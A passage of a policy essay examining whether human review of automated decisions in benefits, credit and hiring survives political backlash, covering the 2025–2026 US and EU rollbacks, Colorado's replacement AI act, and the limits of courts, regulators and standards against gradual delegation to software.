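No published study appears to have measured how well people reviewed software's decisions before and after a ruling, fine or standard required them to do so. Researchers could study several benefits offices that had to introduce human review at different times. They could plant the same kinds of errors in each office's files and record how many the caseworkers caught, how long they took and how many correct scores they overruled. Offices not yet under the requirement would serve as the comparison group.

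If caseworkers caught 10 of 100 planted errors before the requirement and 12 afterwards, the critics would be right about those offices, even though someone now signed every decision. If the caseworkers caught 60 afterwards and did not overrule many more correct scores, the supporters would be right. The study should run for several years because reviewers' habits change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research on Kentucky judges who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and later drifted back to their earlier habits.

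Institutions already hold some of the data. Cigna gave its doctors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared. Medicare's administrators could ask private insurers how long their reviewers spent on each refusal before and after the 2023 rule took effect. Michigan's unemployment agency could compare its fraud findings from before and after it promised human review in 2017.

Regulators would probably have to order new tests of human oversight, because an institution that suspects its review is nominal has little reason to prove it. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine proposes that the EU's AI Act should require such tests. It describes an experiment in which people did not learn to ignore an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice. If regulators ordered tests and published the results, a claimant's lawyer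 could use them to challenge a decision that someone had signed without exercising judgment.

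## Whether quiet gains survive once they become political

Critics of quiet venues expect that a duty to review decisions properly will disappear once opponents notice it, because the public will not defend a rule it has never heard of. Supporters reply that legislatures also repeal famous laws. Both claims were tested in 2025 and 2026, when American and European governments withdrew, rewrote or postponed many of their rules on decision-making software.

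### Why some policies provoke a backlash

Patashnik (2022), in *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State*, argues that many policies now create determined opponents instead of defenders. He defines backlash as widely noticed resistance to a policy change or an attempted one. Political scientists used to emphasise how policies create their own defenders. A state pension, for example, creates millions of pensioners who will vote against anyone who tries to cut it. Patashnik argues that this earlier picture came from a period of milder party conflict.

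Quiet gains create few defenders. If a court orders a benefits office to read every flagged claim, a claimant who gets her money on time will probably never hear of the order.

*Countermobilization* (SoRelle, 2025), a review of Patashnik's 2023 book of the same name, summarises his explanation of when a backlash lasts. Opponents need a motive (such as a large burden that falls on them), the means to organise, and opportunities to press their case. The American system offers many opportunities, since opponents who fail in one institution can try another. Companies that sell or use decision software often have all three, and they, like campaigners, can seek out the venue that favours them.

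Patashnik's main data are 1,932 *New York Times* articles from 1960 to 2019 that mention a backlash over domestic policy. The busiest years were 1964, with 171 articles, and 1966, with 131, but 2016, 2017 and 2019 were also in the top five. In the 1960s the articles were mostly about civil rights, and by the 2010s many were about health care, trade and immigration. The count leaves out any rule a trade association removed without press coverage, so it does not measure how often quiet gains disappear.

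SoRelle thinks Patashnik's definition of backlash may be too broad. She would consider reserving the word for opposition from groups that feel they are losing status, because companies that fight a costly rule are engaged in ordinary interest-group politics. Most opposition to AI rules would not count as backlash under this narrower definition, but it can remove a rule just as effectively.

Some changes provoke no backlash. Patashnik's examples include the extension of welfare benefits to people with felony drug convictions, an unpopular group. He also notes that a backlash does not always lead to a reversal, because existing programmes are hard to dismantle.

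The public can turn against a rule too. Patterson, Anisimova and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reactions to policy action* that costly climate policies can face a backlash from wider audiences as well as from the groups they regulate. If compulsory human review brought back the benefits office's old backlog, some claimants might want the software to decide again.

### How hard each kind of gain is to undo

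How long a duty lasts depends partly on the kind of document that contains it. Suppose a ministry's guidance tells benefits offices to have a caseworker read every flagged claim. A new minister can withdraw that guidance in an afternoon. An American agency that has put the same duty into a regulation usually has to publish a proposal, consider comments and explain its reasons before changing it, and supporters of the duty can sue if the explanation is poor. The table lists instruments from easiest to hardest to undo.

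| Instrument | How opponents can undo it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | New leadership withdraws it | US guidance on hiring algorithms |
| Settlement | It expires, a court changes it, or the agency breaks it and waits for a lawsuit | Michigan's 2017 promise of human review |
| Regulation | The agency repeats the rule-making procedure, a court strikes it down, or the legislature overrides it | Medicare's 2023 rule for private insurers |
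| Judgment about a statute | A higher court reverses it, or the legislature changes the statute | The SCHUFA ruling on credit scores |
| Constitutional ruling | The highest court overrules itself, or the country amends its constitution | *Goldberg v. Kelly* on welfare hearings |

How settlements and regulations should rank against each other is debatable. Idaho has been unable to escape its 2017 settlement over home-care budgets, which has already lasted longer than many regulations do, but a settlement covers only the parties to one dispute.

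A judgment may also protect people for less time than its authority suggests. The Arkansas court barred the home-care algorithm for everyone, but only until the state had announced it properly, which took five months. When a court objects only to the procedure, an agency can correct it and resume the practice, which it can't do if the court bans the practice itself. Legislatures can also work around a ruling. The Dutch parliament passed a new data-sharing law four years after a court stopped SyRI.

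Opponents can also use the most durable instruments. If the US Supreme Court ruled a common kind of state AI law unconstitutional, every state would lose the power to pass such laws, probably for decades.

### The guidance that American agencies withdrew

President Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Three days later, according to Rubenstein's *Federalism & Algorithms*, he told agencies to revise or rescind AI policies that conflicted with his deregulatory agenda. Without needing a vote in Congress, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission took its guidance on hiring algorithms off its website before the end of the month, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents at once that May. One of the 67, issued the previous October, had said that the Fair Credit Reporting Act can cover algorithmic scores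 that employers buy about workers.

The statutes behind the withdrawn guidance stayed in force. Eight months after the bureau's withdrawal, job applicants sued Eightfold under the same credit reporting act, using a similar argument. Mobley's discrimination case against Workday also continued. Applicants therefore lost a regulator's support more than a legal right, though that is still a serious loss for anyone who cannot find a lawyer.

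Some critics of regulation want to go further and remove from federal rules the assumption that a person makes the decision. In 2025, when the White House science office asked which federal rules were holding AI back, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) recommended that the government audit its regulations for "human-centric assumptions" and replace them with standards for how well a system performs.

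ICLE's case is strongest in transport. Pilots need a medical certificate, which makes no sense for an autonomous aircraft, and federal safety standards require a car's brakes to have a foot control. General Motors asked for an exemption for a self-driving car in January 2018. The regulator took 15 months to ask for public comment, and the company withdrew its request in 2020 before the regulator had made a decision.

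The argument is weaker for loans. American lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, and a 2022 circular from the consumer bureau said this duty applies however complex the lender's algorithm is. ICLE calls this a mismatch because some models do not produce clear reasons. In its view, the rule is meant to achieve equal approval rates for similarly qualified groups, which explanations do not directly advance. But applicants also need the reasons to spot mistakes in their files, and a lender could meet a performance standard without employing anyone able to correct those mistakes.

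ICLE also wants future AI regulations to include sunset provisions, under which a rule expires unless it is renewed. Usually a rule's opponents must persuade an agency to act, but under a sunset provision its supporters must, which is hard if the people it protects do not know it exists. However, ICLE would keep general laws against fraud and discrimination, which many of the lawsuits over software depend on.

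### Washington's campaign against state AI laws

A president has much less control over state laws. Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. *Preemption is No Panacea* (Miller and Riddle, 2026) explains that the Supreme Court prefers to leave state law standing when Congress has not made its intention clear. Rubenstein adds that the absence of federal law cannot pre-empt anything.

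The administration's allies therefore tried Congress first. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Miller and Riddle report that 40 state attorneys general and 260 state legislators, from both parties, opposed it. Senators shortened the ban to five years and tied it to federal broadband money, then voted 99–1 to remove it. A second attempt, in a defence bill, failed that December.

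Later versions of the ban exempted "generally applicable" laws. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* explains that these are roughly laws that do not single out AI, though experts disagree about where the line falls. The exemption matters for quiet venues because courts usually judge software under old laws on contracts, discrimination or fair procedure. A claim under such a law is less likely to be pre-empted than one under a new AI statute.

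On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365 (*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2025). He gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The commerce secretary had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, and states with such laws were to lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. Other agencies had to consider whether they could make grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce its AI law while it received the money. A state that accepted would keep its law, but companies could ignore it until the grant ended.

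The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state rules. It directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when its own statute overrides state laws that require AI models to alter "truthful outputs".

Finally, the president asked his advisers to draft a national law that would pre-empt conflicting state laws. He told them to exempt state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and state governments' own purchase and use of AI. The last exemption would still let states set AI rules through purchasing, but it applies only to the draft law, not to the lawsuits or the funding conditions.

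A year later the order had produced little law. The commerce secretary's list was due on 11 March 2026 but had not appeared when the law firm Jenner & Block published *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) that spring. In July the FTC proposed its statement, which says a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme" (FTC 2026). The digital-rights group EFF answered that the FTC cannot pre-empt state laws that Congress has not displaced (EFF 2026). Even if the FTC adopts the statement, it will be guidance, which a later chair can withdraw as quickly as Trump's officials withdrew their predecessors' guidance.

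Six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states had passed more AI rules. By late November Congress had still not enacted a pre-emption statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The sponsors of the leading House bill were rewriting it to let states keep stricter laws.

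### What Colorado gave up and what it kept

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the first broad state law on high-risk AI, and the federal campaign against it came closest to success. The act covered software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, housing or public services, and required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Legislators had already postponed it from February to June 2026 when Elon Musk's xAI sued to stop it on 9 April. The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April, arguing that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintentional disparities but exempted some efforts to increase diversity.

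Colorado's legislature replaced the 2024 act before it took effect and before any court had ruled on it. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), sponsors introduced the new bill on 1 May, the Senate passed it 34–1 on 7 May, and the House passed it 57–6 on 9 May. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May.

The lawsuit and the executive order were only part of the pressure. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also mentions the EU's decision to delay its own AI Act and a bipartisan committee's report recommending the changes. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both the original law and its replacement, told CBS News (2026) that the first law "was pretty aggressive" and that he had perhaps been ahead of his time.

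The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and Goodwin notes that companies no longer have to do impact assessments. But a company must still tell people when it uses such software. If the result is unfavourable, the company must describe the software's role in plain language within 30 days. People can correct wrong data about themselves and ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration".

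A right to human judgment survived a nearly unanimous vote to weaken the law. One likely reason is cost, since a company pays a reviewer only when someone asks. The Justice Department also had not attacked that right. But like the GDPR's right to human intervention, the right does not oblige a company to keep most of its experienced staff. Enforcement will also be mild at first. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and until 2030 he must give a company 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks it can be fixed.

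The old act remained a useful target after its repeal. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that it was still at the centre of the federal campaign that July.

### Europe's Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus to loosen several digital laws. One part concerned the AI Act and another the GDPR.

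The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed to make the starting date depend on whether technical standards or other guidance were ready. *Digital omnibus on AI*, by the law firm CMS, explains that the rules for uses such as hiring and credit would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that the standards or guidance were ready, and the rules for AI built into regulated products after twelve months. The proposal set a final deadline in both cases.

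Parliament and the member states made those final deadlines the fixed starting dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays the duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit, and by a year, to 2 August 2028, for regulated products. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for uses such as hiring and credit.

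The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to late standards and to governments that had not set up supervisory authorities in time. The standards committee therefore helped delay a law passed by elected representatives, though no one on the committee had voted to change it. Under the Commission's version, the committee's pace could have continued to affect the date. The fixed dates prevent that, but if the oversight standard is still unfinished in late 2027, companies can cite its lateness to ask for another delay.

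Some products will be exempt from the duties for longer. If a vendor lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool before December 2027, it can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. This gives vendors a reason to release products early and avoid significant design changes. Lawmakers also softened a duty already in force. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they have to take measures to support that understanding.

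In the same regulation, lawmakers banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. They quickly tightened the law against a harm that everyone could recognise, while postponing the rules on software that decides about jobs and loans. This fits the theory that visible and obscure issues receive different treatment, although a narrow ban is also much easier to write than a general system of oversight.

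The AI regulation left Article 22 of the GDPR unchanged. The Commission had proposed to replace the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with a list of conditions under which such decisions are allowed. A company could have claimed that automation was necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. That would have made it much easier for an online lender to refuse applicants without involving a loan officer. But the GDPR part of the package was still only a proposal when the AI regulation, which amends the AI Act and two laws on aviation and machinery, took effect.

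Britain kept Article 22 of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but Parliament has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most solely automated decisions that do not use sensitive data, provided people can still ask for human intervention.

### What protected the gains that lasted

Medicare's 2023 rule requiring insurers to consider each patient individually is a quiet gain that survived the change to a hostile administration, which dropped a proposal on AI discrimination. The rule was already a regulation, so removing it would have required a formal procedure, whereas the administration could simply abandon the proposal. The rule may also have survived because few politicians want to defend an insurer that refuses care to elderly patients without reading their medical records.

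The guidance on model risk at American banks shows that a weak instrument can also last if nobody with power objects. Banks followed it for fifteen years, under presidents of both parties. In 2026, regulators replaced it with a version that kept most of its advice but had less force.

State AI laws had stronger defenders. Most voters did not follow the fight over the federal ban on these laws, but attorneys general and state legislators did, because they would have lost powers. They formed an effective coalition without a mass movement. Claimants cannot easily form such a coalition, but they may benefit if a rule gives a state official, a union or a professional body something it would lose if the rule were repealed.

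Supporters of quiet venues can fairly say that passing a law publicly doesn't guarantee that it will last either. Legislators weakened or postponed both Colorado's act and the EU's AI Act, which were among the best-known AI laws in the world. But both laws gave companies about two years between adoption and the main duties. Companies could calculate the cost of compliance during that time, so opponents were ready before anyone had received an explanation or a human review under either law.

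Public programmes are more likely to last once people depend on them. Patashnik notes that conservatives made no effort to repeal Medicare after it began, and the Affordable Care Act survived a decade of attempts to overturn it. Human review is unlikely to gain similar support, because most people rarely need it and may not notice when it helps them.

Nobody can yet say whether quiet gains or public laws are reversed more often, because no one keeps a list of quiet gains and a 16-month delay is not equivalent to a repeal. In 2025 and 2026, guidance was easy to remove, but statutes, regulations and court rulings mostly held unless a legislature acted. That record does not support the claim that a gain without a public coalition will soon disappear. It does give an advocacy group that wins favourable guidance a reason to press for a regulation before the next change of government.

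## Which harms of gradual delegation no quiet venue can reach

A regulation that lasts for decades still covers only what the regulator had the power to decide, and the same limit applies to court rulings, technical standards and government contracts. Courts, regulators, standards bodies and purchasing offices have the power to address most wrong decisions about individuals. The larger losses are mostly outside their powers because they come from the combined effect of many decisions, over which none of these institutions has authority.

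### An example in which every step is lawful

The figures in this example are invented. Ten institutions, including a benefits office, a bank, a health insurer and a large employer, each decide 100,000 cases a year. At first, people decide all of them. Every year, each institution hands another tenth of its cases to software, which gets 3% of cases wrong, compared with 5% for people. A caseworker who spends twenty minutes on each case can decide about 4,600 a year.

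| Year | Cases decided by people | Wrong decisions | Caseworkers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 216 |
| 3 | 700,000 | 44,000 | 152 |
| 6 | 400,000 | 38,000 | 87 |
| 9 | 100,000 | 32,000 | 22 |

Each institution's lawyers check every step. A statute lets the benefits office automate its decisions, the bank validates its model, and the employer tests its software for bias. The insurer lets software make only approvals, so a doctor still reviews every refusal. Anyone an institution turns down gets a notice, reasons and a way to appeal. A judge or inspector who compared any year with the one before would find 2,000 fewer mistakes.

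By the ninth year, each institution has about two caseworkers left. If someone needs one decision from each of five institutions, there is a 59% chance that software makes all five. A year later, software decides everything except appeals and the insurer's refusals.

Real institutions would not move so evenly, and the example does not prove that the change is bad. Avoiding 18,000 wrong decisions a year is a large benefit, and many people would accept fewer caseworkers in return. But someone has to weigh that benefit against the loss of people who can make an exception or refuse an order, and nobody who reviewed the individual steps had that job.

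### Where each venue's authority stops

American federal courts require claimants to show a concrete injury that they personally suffered. Having benefits wrongly stopped is such an injury, but a woman whose claim the software decided correctly would struggle to show one unless she could argue, as UnitedHealth's members did, that she had paid for a human decision.

Past cases show how much litigation leaves out. *Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026) analysed 559 federal court opinions in which AI was part of the dispute. In 217 of them, the issue was the use of AI in the litigation itself, such as a filing written by a chatbot. Only 22, or under 5%, concerned discrimination or other unequal treatment, although discrimination and unequal performance across groups made up about 15% of the incidents in a public database of AI harms. Yu and Hutson had also planned a category for the displacement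 of workers but dropped it because they found too few cases. American law generally gives workers no claim against an employer merely for replacing them with software.

These counts probably understate the number of cases about benefits software. Yu and Hutson did not cover state courts, and they searched federal opinions for the words "artificial intelligence", so they could have missed opinions that refer only to an algorithm.

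A country can let people sue even if they haven't been harmed themselves. Dutch associations challenged SyRI that way, and Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, argued that people should have access to justice when AI harms society, even if no one can show individual harm. But a claimant with standing must still show that someone has broken a rule. The Dutch judges could rely on the right to respect for private life, but no comparable right sets how many decisions humans, rather than AI, must make. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, similarly object that individual rights give people little scope to challenge the large-scale shifts of power that AI systems cause.

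Most regulators supervise a single sector. The bank's examiner has no authority over the benefits office, so no sectoral regulator would see all ten institutions. European data protection authorities come closest, because the GDPR applies in almost every field. But if all ten institutions qualify for an exception to Article 22, an authority has no further rule that covers the ten taken together.

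In *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) found a similar gap in EU law on digital products and services. The board examined how ranking and recommendation systems influence users, which is a different problem from delegation inside institutions, but both involve many lawful choices with a large combined effect. The EU's Digital Services Act makes very large platforms assess risks to society, but it contains no enforceable threshold at which a gradual erosion of democracy or of people's thinking requires action if nobody has broken the law.

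The analysis compares this with EU chemicals law, which first dealt with particular substances and hazards. That proved inadequate when people were repeatedly exposed to many chemicals at once, and the EU later adopted a system that considers combined risks. A similar law on delegation might require a government to review all ten institutions together once people decided fewer than half of their cases, which would happen in the sixth year of the example. No existing regulator could adopt such a rule for all ten.

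A technical standard binds only organisations that adopt it or are required to follow it by law or contract. It also usually describes one product or one organisation, which is a growing limitation as companies' AI agents deal directly with one another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides these systems into three tiers. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations share a set of rules, and in the third, agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. An organisation has less control over the risks at each further tier, and the paper identifies some risks that no existing actor can manage. An insurer's agent might report a disputed claim to a bank's agent, which then cuts the customer's credit limit. Both companies could have followed their standards without either being responsible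 for the combined result.

Purchasing rules bind only companies that sell to government. If four of the ten institutions were public bodies, these rules could directly affect at most 400,000 of the million decisions. The private bank, insurer and employer would benefit only if a vendor chose to sell them the same product on the same terms.

### What needs a legislature

A legislature could tax automated decisions, set a minimum share of decisions for people to make, and create an agency to monitor all ten institutions. No quiet venue can do any of this on its own authority. In the ninth year of the example, a tax of $2 on each automated decision would raise $1.8 million. That would pay for 30 more caseworkers at $60,000 each, more than doubling the number left.

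Judges can sometimes extend an existing right, as the US Supreme Court did for welfare recipients in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, but they need a constitution, a statute or earlier cases to build on. Legislators would normally have to create a general right to have a person decide.

North Carolina shows how much AI oversight a government can set up without its legislature. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with nine members of the state's AI advisory council and on 49 documents from 19 states, most of them from North Carolina. A September 2025 executive order told each cabinet agency to set up an AI oversight team and provided for a public collection of high-risk uses. A separate executive policy requires agencies to keep inventories of their AI systems.

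That policy also directs agencies to notify people whom their AI may affect, but by its own terms it creates no right enforceable against the state. If an agency fails to notify a benefits claimant, it has broken an internal instruction, and she cannot sue over it. She can still appeal the decision under the state's general rules on public assistance, but if she doesn't know that software was involved, she has little reason to question its part in the result.

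Gaikwad and colleagues conclude that public enforcement and a private right to sue would need the state's General Assembly. Two bills with enforcement provisions were still in committee in September 2026, and neither had moved since spring 2025. Even if passed, they would do little for the claimant, since one would let victims of deepfakes sue and the other would make AI developers report safety incidents to the attorney general. The advisory council's July 2026 roadmap has 25 recommendations, each with a responsible office and a date. However, one council member told the researchers, "The strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates." For the state's own systems, the researchers found no mention of a statute, budget item or rule that would give affected people a right.

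The study covers one state, and the researchers did not interview any residents who live with these systems. The researchers expect the same pattern wherever an executive can order inventories without the legislature but enforceable rights need a statute. Where the legislature acted first, as in the EU and Colorado, people have gained rights that they or a public authority can enforce, though many of these rights have not yet taken effect.

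A dispute over personal AI agents has run into the same limit. A personal agent is a program that acts online for its user, for example by comparing prices or disputing a bill. Many websites block these agents along with malicious bots. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos et al., 2026) argues that people entitled to use a service should normally be able to send an agent instead. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against a company that deceives customers by secretly blocking their agents. But it cannot simply declare a general right of access, and appeals courts have recently struck down major FTC rules.

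Meanwhile, judges are deciding the question under laws not written for such agents. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity under a computer-hacking statute and won a preliminary order. According to Pattison and colleagues, the emerging test in that case requires an agent to have permission from the website as well as from its user. They prefer legislation because legislators can write new rules without following old precedents. Senator Mark Warner released a draft bill in June 2026.

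One of the paper's writers works for an AI company, and not everyone will want agents to have such broad access, but the point about legal authority depends on neither. It also matters for gradual delegation, because an agent that could dispute a refusal or fill in an appeal would give people some leverage over automated institutions, though they would gain it by delegating more of their own affairs to software.

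A legislature that has the power to act may still ignore the problem. In *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for policymakers, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) report that American state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. They sort AI harms into six groups, including bias, privacy and the economic effects of automation. The loss of human judgment inside institutions is not one of the six, though they say the list is incomplete. They think comprehensive legislation is unlikely soon even for economic harms, which worry many voters.

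### How far each venue reaches into each layer of harm

The ratings in the table are judgments based on the cases and rules in earlier sections, since nobody has measured them.

| Venue | Wrong decisions about individuals | Human judgment lost in one institution | Influence lost across society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Strong, if the person can sue and obtain the records | Weak, unless a law or contract calls for a human decision | Almost none |
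| Regulators | Strong within their field, but often slow | Moderate, if the statute lets inspectors ask who checks the software | Weak |
| Standards bodies | Moderate, by making mistakes easier to find and reverse | Weak, since managers decide how many staff to keep | Almost none |
| Purchasing offices | Moderate, through rights to records and explanations | Moderate in public bodies that also pay for staff | Weak, and only in government |

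The middle column is the most uncertain. American bank regulators' old guidance on model risk suggests that a regulator can protect some expertise without a public campaign. But the guidance called for experts to examine the model rather than decide cases. It is debatable whether their work preserves human judgment or replaces it with a narrower kind.

The last column is weak because quiet venues can do only part of what a full response requires. Kulveit and colleagues call for progress on four tasks: measuring the loss of human influence, preventing AI from accumulating too much influence, strengthening human control over key institutions, and keeping society's systems as a whole aligned with human interests. Quiet venues can contribute a good deal to measurement and can strengthen control in particular institutions. Limiting AI's total influence would require a law that covers many sectors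 at once, and no existing institution is responsible for keeping society's systems as a whole aligned with human interests.

### Whether quiet gains keep later choices open

Defenders of quiet venues can accept these limits and still argue for using such venues now. A legislature that takes up the problem in ten years will need evidence of what has happened and institutions that can still change course. Court rulings, records and default settings could preserve both.

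In the invented example, a law requiring people to make half of all decisions would not force the institutions to hire anyone if it passed in the third year, because they would still employ 152 caseworkers and need only 108. If the same law passed in the ninth year, they would have to hire 86 more, and only 22 experienced caseworkers would be left to train them. A contract that required vendors to report how many cases people had decided could alert legislators while the change was still easy to reverse.

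Record-keeping duties have also lasted longer than some other protections. The US government first required agencies to list their AI uses in December 2020, and that duty survived two changes of president. A duty to tell people about AI and let them opt out was introduced in 2024 and gone by April 2025, as Gaikwad and colleagues note. The inventories would need to improve, however. Maryland lists 75 uses and Connecticut 31 systems, but these counts do not show how many decisions each system makes a year.

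Kommerskollegium also favours working with existing law. Although it identifies a gap, it asks for stronger enforcement, better access to data and more effective supervision rather than new legislation. Starting there is sensible if officials don't yet know how large the combined effects are.

Records could make legislators less likely to act. Gaikwad and colleagues call this risk "legitimacy before protection", in which people see a public inventory and assume that someone has dealt with the problem. They have not shown that this happens, but they say how to check. North Carolina's roadmap promises a public feedback channel by December 2026 and disclosure of AI in benefits decisions by March 2027. If officials cite the roadmap as a reason to wait, or as proof that people are already protected, the worry will have been justified.

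A more pessimistic objection comes from *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026), which simulates institutions that rely on AI far more capable than today's. In the simulation, people's capacity to govern falls too low to recover within 15 to 20 years if nothing is done. Ways to contest decisions and a guaranteed minimum of attention for serious problems delay this to 25 to 35 years. The simulation assumes that institutions treat human deliberation as an inefficiency to reduce, so it cannot show that real ones will, and its timelines deserve little weight.

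Even if the simulation were right, ten or fifteen extra years would be valuable. Sahoo proposes constitutionally protected budgets for preventing long-term problems and a requirement that people deliberate on the most important decisions. Legislatures or voters would have to adopt both, and they could use the time to do it.
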